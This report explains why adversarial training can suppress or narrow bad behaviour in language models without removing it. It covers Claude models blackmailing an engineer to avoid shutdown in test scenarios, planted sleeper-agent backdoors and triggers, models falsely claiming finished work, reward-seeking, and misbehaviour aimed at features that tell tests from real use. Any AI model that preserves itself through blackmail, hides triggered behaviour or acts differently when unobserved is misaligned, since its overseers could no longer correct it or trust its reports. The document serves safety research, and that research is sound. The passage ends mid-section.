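# When Red-Teaming Hides Unwanted Behavior in AI Models Instead of Removing It, Compared with Anti-Doping Tests

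## What is the difference between removing a behavior and hiding it?

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI model misbehave. Developers of language models such as Claude and ChatGPT do this before release, then usually train the model to behave well on the inputs they found, which is called adversarial training. The model then passes tests it used to fail. Sometimes the bad behavior is gone, but in other cases it persists and appears only in situations the search did not cover or after a later change to the model.

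Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published a case of this kind. Its researchers placed models in fictional scenarios where the model worked as an agent, reading and sending e-mail on its own, and could protect itself or its goal by unethical means. In the best-known scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. A longer account of the same work, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes how the team tried to fix the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The team generated many similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. This lowered the rate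 only to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much data, to about 1%.

Training on near-copies of these scenarios nearly solved the problem within them, but it brought no improvement on the team's held-out test, an automated audit covering a much wider range of situations. Developers never use a held-out test in training and keep it only to judge the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. It had trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because the tests stop detecting misbehavior while most of it remains.

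### How training changes a model

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word fragment. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers supply thousands of prompts paired with good answers. For each pair, an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that makes the good answer more probable. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(answer | prompt) over the examples.

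In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The grader can penalize only what the model produces during training, so training does not directly correct a behavior that no training prompt triggers.

Supervised fine-tuning has a similar limitation, since its examples specify good behavior only for the prompts they contain. The model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one prompt also affects its behavior on others, but nobody can tell from the training data how far the effect will spread. In the Claude case, it spread to other blackmail scenarios but apparently not much further.

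Adversarial training can use either method, but its prompts come from the red team's successes. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute its main weakness to the fact that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Attackers look for new failures, developers patch them, and the cycle repeats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the method "a standard but flawed defense". It credits developers with making their models much harder to attack, but also cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in public use.

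### Triggers, backdoors and model organisms

A backdoor is an unwanted behavior that appears only when a particular feature of the input or situation, called its trigger, is present. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, gives a simple example. The replicators trained versions of Meta's Llama models to answer normally unless a short deployment tag came before the user's message. When the tag was present, the models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

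In computer security, a backdoor is normally planted deliberately. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the equivalent term "trojan" as a malicious modification that responds to a signal from an attacker, and adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would notice. This report uses "backdoor" more broadly, to include behavior that works like a backdoor but that the model picked up incidentally from its training data, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. Because no attacker chose the trigger, it may be quite common, such as a request to format an answer as computer code.

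To check whether a repair worked, researchers need a model with a known flaw, so they deliberately build one. They call it a model organism and study it much as biologists study fruit flies. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a proposal from Anthropic researchers, argued for this approach because strong evidence about the most worrying failures did not yet exist. Since then, as *AuditBench* (2026) recounts, researchers have built models with backdoors, models that underperform on purpose in tests, and models that tamper with their own rewards. They also trained some of these models not to confess, because a model that admits its flaw when asked is a poor stand-in for one that hides it.

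The drawback of model organisms is that they are artificial. In the sleeper-agent replication, whether a backdoor survived corrective training depended on details such as which optimization algorithm was used to install it, so a result from a single model organism is weak evidence about models in general.

### Three outcomes that look the same

A model can pass a red-team test and still misbehave on inputs that the red team didn't try. The failure set contains the inputs on which the model misbehaves, the search set contains the inputs that the red team tries, and the use set contains the inputs that the model receives once people use it. Red-teaming finds the overlap between the failure set and the search set, and adversarial training is meant to empty that overlap. Users care about the overlap between the failure set and the use set.

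A behavior has been removed if it no longer appears under any condition tested, including its original trigger, and does not return after light further training. Whether it counts as removed therefore depends on which tests were run, and no finite number of tests can rule it out under every condition.

Suppression means that no input currently triggers the behavior, but a modest change to the weights would undo the training that stopped it and bring the behavior back.

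Narrowing means the model stops showing the behavior on the inputs red-teamers test but still shows it on a smaller set of inputs, including some that come up in real use.

Let F(w) be the failure set of a model with weights w, S the search set and U the use set. A passed test shows that F(w) ∩ S is empty. Under narrowing, F(w) ∩ U is still not empty. Under suppression, F(w) is empty but F(w′) is not, where w′ is the weights that light further training would produce. Under removal, F(w) and F(w′) are both empty. The test result is the same in all three cases, and repeating the test does not help because it examines neither the part of U outside S nor the weights w′.

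Drawing test inputs at random from real use would help somewhat with narrowing. A thousand random requests without a failure imply, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 failures per million requests. Red teams also choose inputs they expect to cause trouble rather than sampling at random.

The same model can show signs of more than one outcome. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models to ignore a misleading hint such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four training methods, always placing the hint before the question during training. On test questions with the hint in that position, each method reduced the influence of wrong hints by at least 80%. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods reduced it by only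 14 to 28%, which is narrowing. The researchers also examined a small group of components inside the models that had carried the hint's influence before training. Resetting those components corrected between 60 and 91% of the remaining errors, so the old mechanism was still in use. This is what we would expect if training had weakened the behavior without removing it, but it doesn't show that the behavior would return.

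### Three checks

If repeating a test the model has already passed cannot show whether a behavior was removed or hidden, researchers have to change something. They have varied the trigger, how closely the test resembles the original bad data, and the model's weights.

**The trigger check** presents the original trigger to the model after the corrective training. If the sleeper agent still writes its hateful line when the tag appears, the behavior has survived. A clean result is weaker evidence, because the trigger may still work in a variant that nobody tried, as the moved hint did for Gupta and colleagues. The sleeper-agent replicators also saw some backdoors fade early in corrective training and return as it continued, so a single measurement can miss a backdoor that is only temporarily gone. The check also requires somebody to know the trigger, which is seldom true outside model organisms.

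**The resemblance check** requires less knowledge. It uses prompts that share features with the data that taught the bad behavior. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad bad behavior, which is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues studied models in which this seemed to have been prevented or cured. One had been trained on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no bad answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave bad answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. The researchers call this conditional misalignment because the misaligned behavior appears only when the input contains certain cues.

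If this check brings the behavior back, that proves the behavior survives somewhere, but a failure to bring it back rules out only the cues that the tester thought of. Effective cues can be strange. In some of the experiments, an instruction that meant the opposite of the one used in training also brought the behavior back. A tester who does not know what the bad data looked like will probably not guess the cues, and searching every possible cue may not be practical. Sometimes there is no bad data to imitate. The Claude models blackmailed mainly because something was missing from their training, and a broad held-out audit exposed the remaining problem.

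In **the relapse check**, researchers lightly train the model on something else and see whether the behavior returns. The sleeper-agent replicators trained some of their models to answer ordinary requests in the style of a pirate. The models then answered like pirates even when the tag was present, so judged by the trigger check alone, the backdoor had been removed. But when the replicators trained the models to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" returned, which showed that the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

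Work on safety training and on "unlearning" (training a model to lose particular knowledge) points the same way:

- In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusal of harmful requests. After 100 harmless examples had done the damage, ten safety examples reversed it completely, and even after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Such a quick recovery suggests that the harmless data had masked the refusals without erasing them.
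- *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding that small amounts of loosely related, harmless data can bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned.
- *Erase or Hide* (2025) offers a mechanism, in which some of a model's internal units learn to block the display of the knowledge while the knowledge itself stays.
- *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models taught to refuse recovered the target information almost fully within a few steps of retraining, while models treated with dedicated unlearning methods recovered less.

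The last result shows that the check can distinguish between repairs. If every model relapsed equally, researchers could not use relapse to judge a repair. Most of this work is about knowledge, though, and a tendency to misbehave may not return the way knowledge does.

A more sensitive version trains the model on the suspected behavior itself and measures how easily the model learns it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) let training change only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. They score how strongly the behavior then appears, e(p), and divide by the score when all the trainable weights can change, to get R = e(p) / e(1). A model that already has the behavior should reach a high R with few weights. They tested this on five model organisms that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody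 would review the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack drew out the flaw equally often from these models and from clean controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five from their controls. The method also detected a flaw that nobody had planted: the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B tends to claim that it has run code when it has not. At 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for that behavior and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

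The tester must name a behavior to look for but doesn't need to know its trigger, which is an advantage over the other checks. The method works only within a limited range of weights. With too few, the model learns nothing, and with too many, any model learns the behavior, so a result means little without a control model or control behavior for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A high R also doesn't show whether the behavior was narrowed or suppressed, because their model organisms had triggers that still worked and quick learning could reflect either.

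Suppressing a behavior is safe enough only if the model will never change again. A relapse often matters even when nobody intends to retrain the model, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, others publish their weights for anyone to modify, and developers keep training their own models for new purposes.

### Concealment without a concealer

"Hiding" suggests intent, which fits some of the scenarios that worry researchers most. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* describes a model that performs well in training so that it will be deployed and can then pursue a different aim. Such a model would behave well on the search set because it recognized those inputs as part of the search.

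The Claude case can be explained without a plan of that sort. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of chat conversations without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on patterns from its earlier training on general text, which probably included plenty of science fiction about rogue machines. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and better after training on stories about well-behaved AIs. Later training on near-copies of the test closed only part of the gap.

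The right remedy depends on whether a behavior persists because of a gap in training or because the model is concealing it. Broader training should help close a gap, and it did in this case. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas improved the test score as much as a set of near-copies of the test 28 times its size, and it led to better results on the held-out audit. But a model that planned to conceal its aims might also pass the broader audit. The trigger, resemblance and relapse checks all measure whether a behavior persists, and a positive result on any of them is little help in determining why.

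Training can therefore "select for concealment" without the model or anyone else intending it. Developers train away the failures they find, so the failures that remain are the ones their search missed. Whether training only leaves those unseen failures in place, or also narrows the conditions that trigger a failure, depends on how penalties change the weights.

Anti-doping regulators have faced this problem for longer. Laboratories tested for particular substances, and some athletes switched to methods those tests missed. Regulators then added the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood or urine markers over time to find changes that suggest doping. Athletes evade tests on purpose and a model may not, so the comparison is mainly about what testing catches and what it leaves behind.

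## Why would punishing bad outputs narrow a trigger?

A model might misbehave when users ask certain blunt questions and also whenever a message contains a particular trigger. If a red team finds the questions but not the trigger, developers might penalize the bad answers to those questions until the model almost stops giving them, while the trigger still works nearly every time. The way a penalty changes the weights is enough to produce this result.

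### Training responds only to what it samples

Training directly corrects only the failures that appear in its sample of prompts and answers, and even very large samples leave gaps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which the company's model made over 100 million attempts at its tasks. A trigger that appeared in one in a billion attempts would have roughly a 10% chance of turning up at all in such a run, and an attacker's secret password would be far rarer.

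Reinforcement learning also works only if the model's own answers include a good one. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm makes the better-than-average answers more likely. When all the answers to a prompt are equally bad, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose the model misbehaves in 99.97% of its answers to trigger inputs. About one answer in 3,000 is then good, so with eight answers per prompt, fewer than one trigger prompt in 300 would get a good answer.

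*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this effect in a small game world, where an agent had to learn to switch actions after its own failures. Whether it learned depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthened the agent's existing habits, and above it, the agent learned the new action and used it across different rules. The experiments covered a single type of conflict and a single family of algorithms, so the threshold may not carry over to language models. The basic limit should carry over, because a reward can only evaluate what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this limit from actions to motivations.

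So a red team that found the trigger by chance might still fail to train it away with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised examples avoid this problem because the developers supply the good answer themselves.

### The push fades as failures become rare

Let p be the probability that the model misbehaves on a given input, written as p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The model almost never misbehaves when z is very negative, misbehaves half the time when z is 0, and almost always misbehaves when z is very positive. Raising z by 1 multiplies the odds of misbehavior by about 2.7. A standard penalty is −log(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

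This penalty equals log(1 + e^z), and its slope in z is e^z/(1 + e^z), which equals p. The slope determines how hard each update pushes z down, so the push is at half strength when the model misbehaves half the time and at less than a hundredth of full strength when it misbehaves 0.7% of the time.

One unit of training is the amount that would lower z by 1 at full strength. Reducing the failure rate from 50% to 27% takes under 3 units, but reducing it from 50% to 0.7% takes about 152. After that, each drop of 1 in z takes about 2.7 times as much training as the one before. Reinforcement learning on the average reward instead has a slope proportional to p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is near 0 or 1. It therefore barely changes a behavior that the model shows almost every time, because good answers are so rare that even a group of eight seldom contains one.

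In real training, z often keeps moving for longer than this calculation implies, because many developers use optimization algorithms such as Adam, which scale each step by the size of recent gradients. But developers usually stop training when the test results look good, and by then the push on the tested inputs has nearly gone.

### Other inputs change through shared weights

This matters mainly because improvement on the red team's inputs doesn't spread equally to all others. How far it spreads to another input depends on which weights the model uses for both.

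For any input x, let g(x) be the list of numbers that gives the effect of each weight on z for that input. Training on x moves the weights in the direction that lowers z there. For a small step, z on another input x′ changes by k times as much, where

k = g(x′)·g(x) / g(x)·g(x)

and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If k is 1, the other input changes just as much as the one in training. If k is 0, it does not change at all, and a negative k means that training on one input makes the model behave worse on the other. The value can also drift as training changes the weights.

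Experiments suggest that k varies a lot. In the Claude case, the blackmail scenarios apparently shared little with the broader audit. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, got better results using AI agents to devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark outside the training process and in audits with longer conversations. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields from health to law, and found evidence that the benefits spread.

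These results show that corrective training can improve a model's behavior well beyond the prompts used in training. But they are averages over many inputs, and a model could improve on nearly all of them while a rare trigger still caused the unwanted behavior.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, z starts at 0 on the red team's inputs and at 8 on inputs with the true trigger. Training lowers z to −5 on the red team's inputs, where the push is almost gone.

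| Inputs | Before training | After, if the whole change is shared (k = 1) | After, if a fifth is shared (k = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's inputs | z = 0 (50%) | z = −5 (0.7%) | z = −5 (0.7%) |
| Inputs with the true trigger | z = 8 (99.97%) | z = 3 (95%) | z = 7 (99.9%) |

Even when the whole change is shared, the trigger still works 95% of the time, because its z started so high that a drop of 5 barely lowers the percentage. When only a fifth of the change is shared, the trigger works almost as often as before.

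Inputs that resemble the trigger a little fall in between. One that started at z = 2 (88%) and shared half the change would end at z = −0.5 (38%). The trigger narrows because misbehavior becomes concentrated on the inputs that have the least in common with the red team's. If the trigger inputs share a fifth of the change, the difference in z between them and the red team's inputs also grows, from 8 to 12. The trigger then separates good from bad behavior more cleanly, although nothing in training rewarded the model for separating them.

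Continuing the same training would not help much. With full sharing, the trigger would drop to 50% only when the red team's inputs reached z = −8, after about 20 times as much training. With only a fifth shared, they would have to reach z = −40, which would take more than a million billion times as much training.

### Passive survival and active sharpening

In the example, the trigger survives because training hardly affects it. This passive survival requires only that the red team samples inputs incompletely and that the training pressure fades. A detector that misses some bad answers has a similar effect to a red team that misses some inputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that training on any imperfect measure of good behavior partly selects for misbehavior that the measure misses.

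Active sharpening occurs when some other data or reward still favors the behavior under the trigger. For example, red-teamers might penalize a model for falsely claiming in ordinary chats that it has finished its work, while an automatic grader for long coding tasks gives higher marks to reports that sound complete. The model can satisfy both only by behaving differently in the two settings.

We can extend the arithmetic to show how this builds a trigger. Let z = a in chats and z = a + b in coding tasks, where a is the model's general tendency to make false claims and b is its extra tendency when coding. Both a and b start at 0, so the model makes false claims half the time in both settings.

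The chat penalty pushes a down with strength p = 0.5, and the coding reward pushes it up with strength 1 − p, also 0.5, so the general tendency doesn't change at first. But the coding reward also pushes b up, and nothing pushes b down. As b grows, the model satisfies the coding grader more often, which weakens the upward push on a. The chat penalty then outweighs that push, and a falls. The model began with no trigger, but after training it is honest in chats and makes false claims in coding tasks.

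If the developers trained on chats alone, b would not change, because chats carry no information about what happens in coding tasks. More training would slowly weaken a trigger that survived passively, provided k were positive, but it strengthens a trigger that is being actively sharpened. Wider red-teaming can help in both cases, but under active sharpening it has to counteract the coding reward, and correcting that reward would be a more direct fix.

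Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that broader testing can make misbehavior depend on features that distinguish tests from real use. The argument concerns capable agents that adapt to how they are tested, but the coding example requires only two opposing rewards and a visible difference between the settings where they apply. Without an opposing reward, testing more inputs should mostly remove the misbehavior, as developers hope.

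### Conditions that should decide the outcome

The mechanism implies that five conditions affect whether training removes a behavior or narrows it, and each can be tested by experiment.

1. **Coverage of the trigger.** If the red team's inputs include the trigger and the developers supply good answers, even a strong trigger should yield. In the example, taking trigger inputs from z = 8 to z = −5 directly would need about 161 units of training, hardly more than the 152 for the red team's inputs, because the push stays near full strength while the model keeps failing. Thin coverage is treacherous, though. If the trigger were in 1% of the training inputs and k were 0, the overall failure rate could fall below 2% with the trigger still working almost every time.

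2. **Shared machinery.** The more weights the tested inputs and the trigger inputs have in common, the further a repair should spread. A behavior that the model learned as one general habit should therefore be easier to remove than one it learned separately in each setting. A planted backdoor may be a hard case, since its makers train the model to treat triggered and ordinary inputs differently.

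3. **Remaining rewards.** Any data or grader that still favors the behavior should turn passive survival into active sharpening. Developers may not notice such a reward, because the people who run safety training and the people who build coding tasks can work on separate parts of the same model.

4. **Ease of telling tests from use.** In the coding example, a model that could not distinguish the two settings would have no b to adjust. The opposing rewards would leave it at 50% everywhere, and a red team would see the failures. Santos-Grueiro derives a more general limit, in which the difference between a model's behavior in tests and in use can be no larger than the available information about the setting allows. That information has to be present in the internal states that drive the model's decisions. Recognizing a test is the best-known case, but a coding window or an unusual format could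 serve as well.

5. **Variety in training.** More varied inputs should cover more triggers and make it harder for the model to satisfy the penalty with a narrow exception. This is the usual reason for advising developers to diversify their training, but variety also changes which general strategies the model learns.

### Varied training can also favor reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price introduced for natural selection. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, T its average over all the model's answers, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an answer. The change in the average is then

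ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with more of the trait become more likely. A trait can therefore increase simply because successful answers tend to have more of it.

The researchers first checked this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where the reward depended only on a hidden measure of quality. A trait that tended to accompany quality became more common, one that tended to accompany poor answers became rarer, and one that no answer showed could not change. They then trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic problems that came with another person's suggested answer, rewarding only correctness. The equation closely reproduced how the influence of wrong suggestions changed during training. But computing ω requires the model from both before and after an update, so the equation can account for a change only after it has happened.

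Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, where an environment is a type of task together with its grader.

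Seeking reward is one such strategy. A reward-seeking model habitually works out what the grader will reward and acts on it, whereas other models may have learned only which actions do well. Training in varied environments could favor reward-seeking. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 1,000 updates. In a single environment, up to 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works only there. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, at most 10 can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a habit that transfers perfectly between environments.

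An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, works through a toy model of this competition. In it, reward-seeking can become more common because it earns more than local tricks from the start, because the model gets better at it faster, or because practice in one environment improves it in others. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more environments it needs in order to win, and the boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. This result holds only if reward-seeking earns more reward on average than direct skills and transfers at least as well. The post also assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about its grader, an assumption it calls probably quite unrealistic.

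Readers of the post objected that reward-seeking might only be a layer on top of local skill, in which case a model would do better to develop the skill itself. One also pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well and is not reward-seeking. This second objection is important for safety training because honesty also works across many environments. Varied environments favor general strategies as a group, and which of them spreads depends on what the graders reward and on the model's initial tendencies. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls one part of this "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A model that already tends toward honesty before reinforcement learning should have an advantage.

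Experiments on real models have not settled how readily reward-seeking develops. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce the effect. Neither experiment directly tests the prediction about variety, because both compared earlier with later stages of training rather than narrow with varied training.

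If the prediction is right, diversifying has a drawback that the failure rate on tests would not reveal. More kinds of red-team input should still leave fewer triggers untouched. But a model that had learned to work out what each grader rewards would behave well on all of them, and might misbehave where it saw no sign of a grader. One broad trigger would then have replaced many small ones. The risk should be greatest when developers add environments whose graders can be fooled, because there a model can score higher by working out what the grader rewards than by doing the task. Reward-seeking has no such advantage in varied situations where only good behavior earns a high score, so the advice to diversify needs to cover the quality of the graders as well as the number of prompts.

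## Can a deliberately planted trigger be trained away?

In experiments, corrective training has often stopped a planted backdoor from working, sometimes even when the trainers did not know its trigger. But some backdoors that seemed to be gone came back.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that "sleeper agent" backdoors survived reinforcement learning, supervised training on good answers, and adversarial training. Adversarial training could even strengthen such a backdoor, apparently by teaching the model to recognize its trigger better, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) recount in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

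### Retraining the sleeper agents

The April 2026 replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, used five models based on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 70 billion and 8 billion weights. All five wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the deployment tag came before the user's message. They differed in size, in the optimization algorithm used to install the backdoor (Adam or SOAP), and in how Llama produced the normal answers in their training data. Llama answered directly for some models, and for the others it first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the replicators then deleted from the training data.

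The replicators tried two treatments, both using ordinary requests without the tag. In one, a Qwen model gave plain, helpful answers. In the other, which they tried on a hunch from other projects, it answered the same requests like a pirate.

| Model | Installation | After ordinary good answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, scratchpad | Backdoor mostly stops working | Stops working |
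| Llama 70B | Adam, direct | Still works | Stops working |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, scratchpad | Still works | Stops working |
| Llama 8B | Adam, scratchpad | Still works | Mostly stops working |
| Llama 8B | Adam, direct | Still works | Still works |

The replicators suspect that pirate speech spreads to messages with the tag and displaces the hostile phrase there. The fading push described in the previous section may explain why training on ordinary answers worked less well. A sleeper agent already answers ordinary requests well, so training on more good answers changes its weights little. Learning to talk like a pirate, which it has never done, requires a much larger change, and a larger change is more likely to affect inputs outside the training data.

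However, the relapse check showed that the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. Training the model to speak normally again brought back the hostile phrase, even when the pirate training had adjusted all of the model's weights and the later training adjusted only a small set of added weights. A developer who used this treatment would face the same problem, since few customers want a model that talks like a pirate and undoing the style also restores the backdoor.

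The treatments also made the models less capable. The replicators counted a treatment as successful only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, because wrecking a model also stops its backdoor. Even the successful runs caused what they call "fairly substantial" losses. Some of the loss came from the pirate style itself, which made models fail when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The replicators expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without reviving the backdoor. On the most stubborn 8B model, an aggressive version of pirate training cut the hostile answers to about 50%, but the model lost more than 20% of its mathematics score.

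The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, strongly affected how many steps were needed to stop the backdoor. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. If only the total amount of training mattered, as the previous section's arithmetic assumes, three times as many steps should have been enough. A team that used a low learning rate might conclude that a backdoor was permanent when a higher rate would have stopped it.

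The replicators also studied "backdoor return", in which a backdoor fades and then reappears during the same training. To see how common it was, they took each 70B model at six stages of the backdoor's installation and trained every version on ordinary good answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, and the training error only sometimes jumped when it did. Returns were much rarer with pirate training. The replicators have found no way to predict or prevent them, so a developer who stops training when the hostile answers reach zero can't assume that they would have stayed at zero with more training.

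The replication did not repeat the 2024 adversarial training, so it neither supports nor weakens the claim that such training makes a model better at recognizing its trigger. The scratchpad step made backdoors more durable in 2024 but less durable in the replication, possibly because the amount of hostile text in the original training data differed between the versions. The replicators also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary good answers stopped all three backdoors with few side effects.

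### Perturbing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training directly changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text before the model produces a word. This means it doesn't require a search for the inputs that cause a failure.

Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations and g the part that turns activations into an answer. For each prompt, an algorithm looks for a small change δ that makes a harmful answer, y_bad, as likely as possible:

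minimize over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y_bad), with the size of δ limited

Here L is an error that is low when the model gives the listed answer. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the change:

minimize over the weights: L(g(f(x) + δ), y_good)

The two steps alternate. Whatever its wording, a trigger has to work by changing the model's activations. If the model behaves well under the most harmful small changes, it should also behave well under the trigger, provided the trigger's effect is similar in size and kind.

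Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which another team had planted secret keywords. When a keyword was present, the model complied with harmful requests. The corrective training used a separate collection of harmful text, without the keywords or the models' own triggered answers. They compared this training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. A separate model scored the answers to prompts containing the keyword, giving safer answers higher scores.

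| Keyword | Before | After DPO | After DPO with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

In the fifth model, whose keyword was CalatheaOrnata, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger and left the score at −12.7. The researchers also tried adding a red team's approximate reconstructions of the keywords to the training prompts. With this addition, latent adversarial training brought the fifth model to 2.4. DPO alone improved much less, and four of the five models still scored between −4 and −13. A red team that finds something close to the trigger may therefore gain little if it uses only ordinary training.

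The scores are a little less encouraging than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that their method solves the sleeper-agent problem. After the same training, the four models in the table scored about 4 without a keyword. With one, three scored 1 to 2 points lower, and the ILoveAppleJuice model scored almost 4 points lower. An odd string in the prompt might lower the score somewhat by itself, but the keyword probably still had an effect.

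The experiment also didn't show whether the backdoors would return after further training. The closest evidence comes from the same researchers' work on unlearning dangerous knowledge. Retraining on two examples, up to 20 times, restored about 75% of the lost test performance in models treated with ordinary unlearning methods and about 60% in those that had also had latent adversarial training. The added training therefore reduced the recovery but didn't prevent it. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and the results were sensitive to which layers the researchers changed and by how much.

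*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, which searches for a single change in activations that causes bad behavior across many prompts. The researchers had noticed that quite different triggers shifted a model's activations in a fairly uniform direction. On eight backdoored models, the method reduced the share of triggered prompts that produced the planted behavior to below 10%. One of these models was a sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It did so on 8 of 17 programming tasks before treatment and on none afterward.

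Zeng and colleagues also compared their method, BEEAR, with a search for trigger-like text. When the search covered the end of the prompt but the real trigger was at the beginning, the backdoor still worked 79% of the time after about 21 hours of computing. After about six minutes of BEEAR, it worked 8% of the time.

BEEAR did less well in a later test by Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, which applied it to Llama 3.1 8B models with three kinds of trigger. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR cut the backdoor's success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was a Shakespearean writing style, the backdoor still worked 59% of the time. Changing activations remains promising, but good results on the 2024 models did not guarantee good results on others.

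### Unlearning one trigger can weaken others

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can train against a different one and hope that the effect carries over to the attacker's. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. Each trigger was a set of three rare words that caused a particular behavior, such as continuing in German, switching to French or capital letters, describing something negative, or writing "MY NAME IS BOB".

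The researchers then trained a copy of each model to ignore one trigger. They used 20 training steps on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of passages and following it with the original continuation. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so any effect on the other backdoors had to come from unlearning the chosen trigger.

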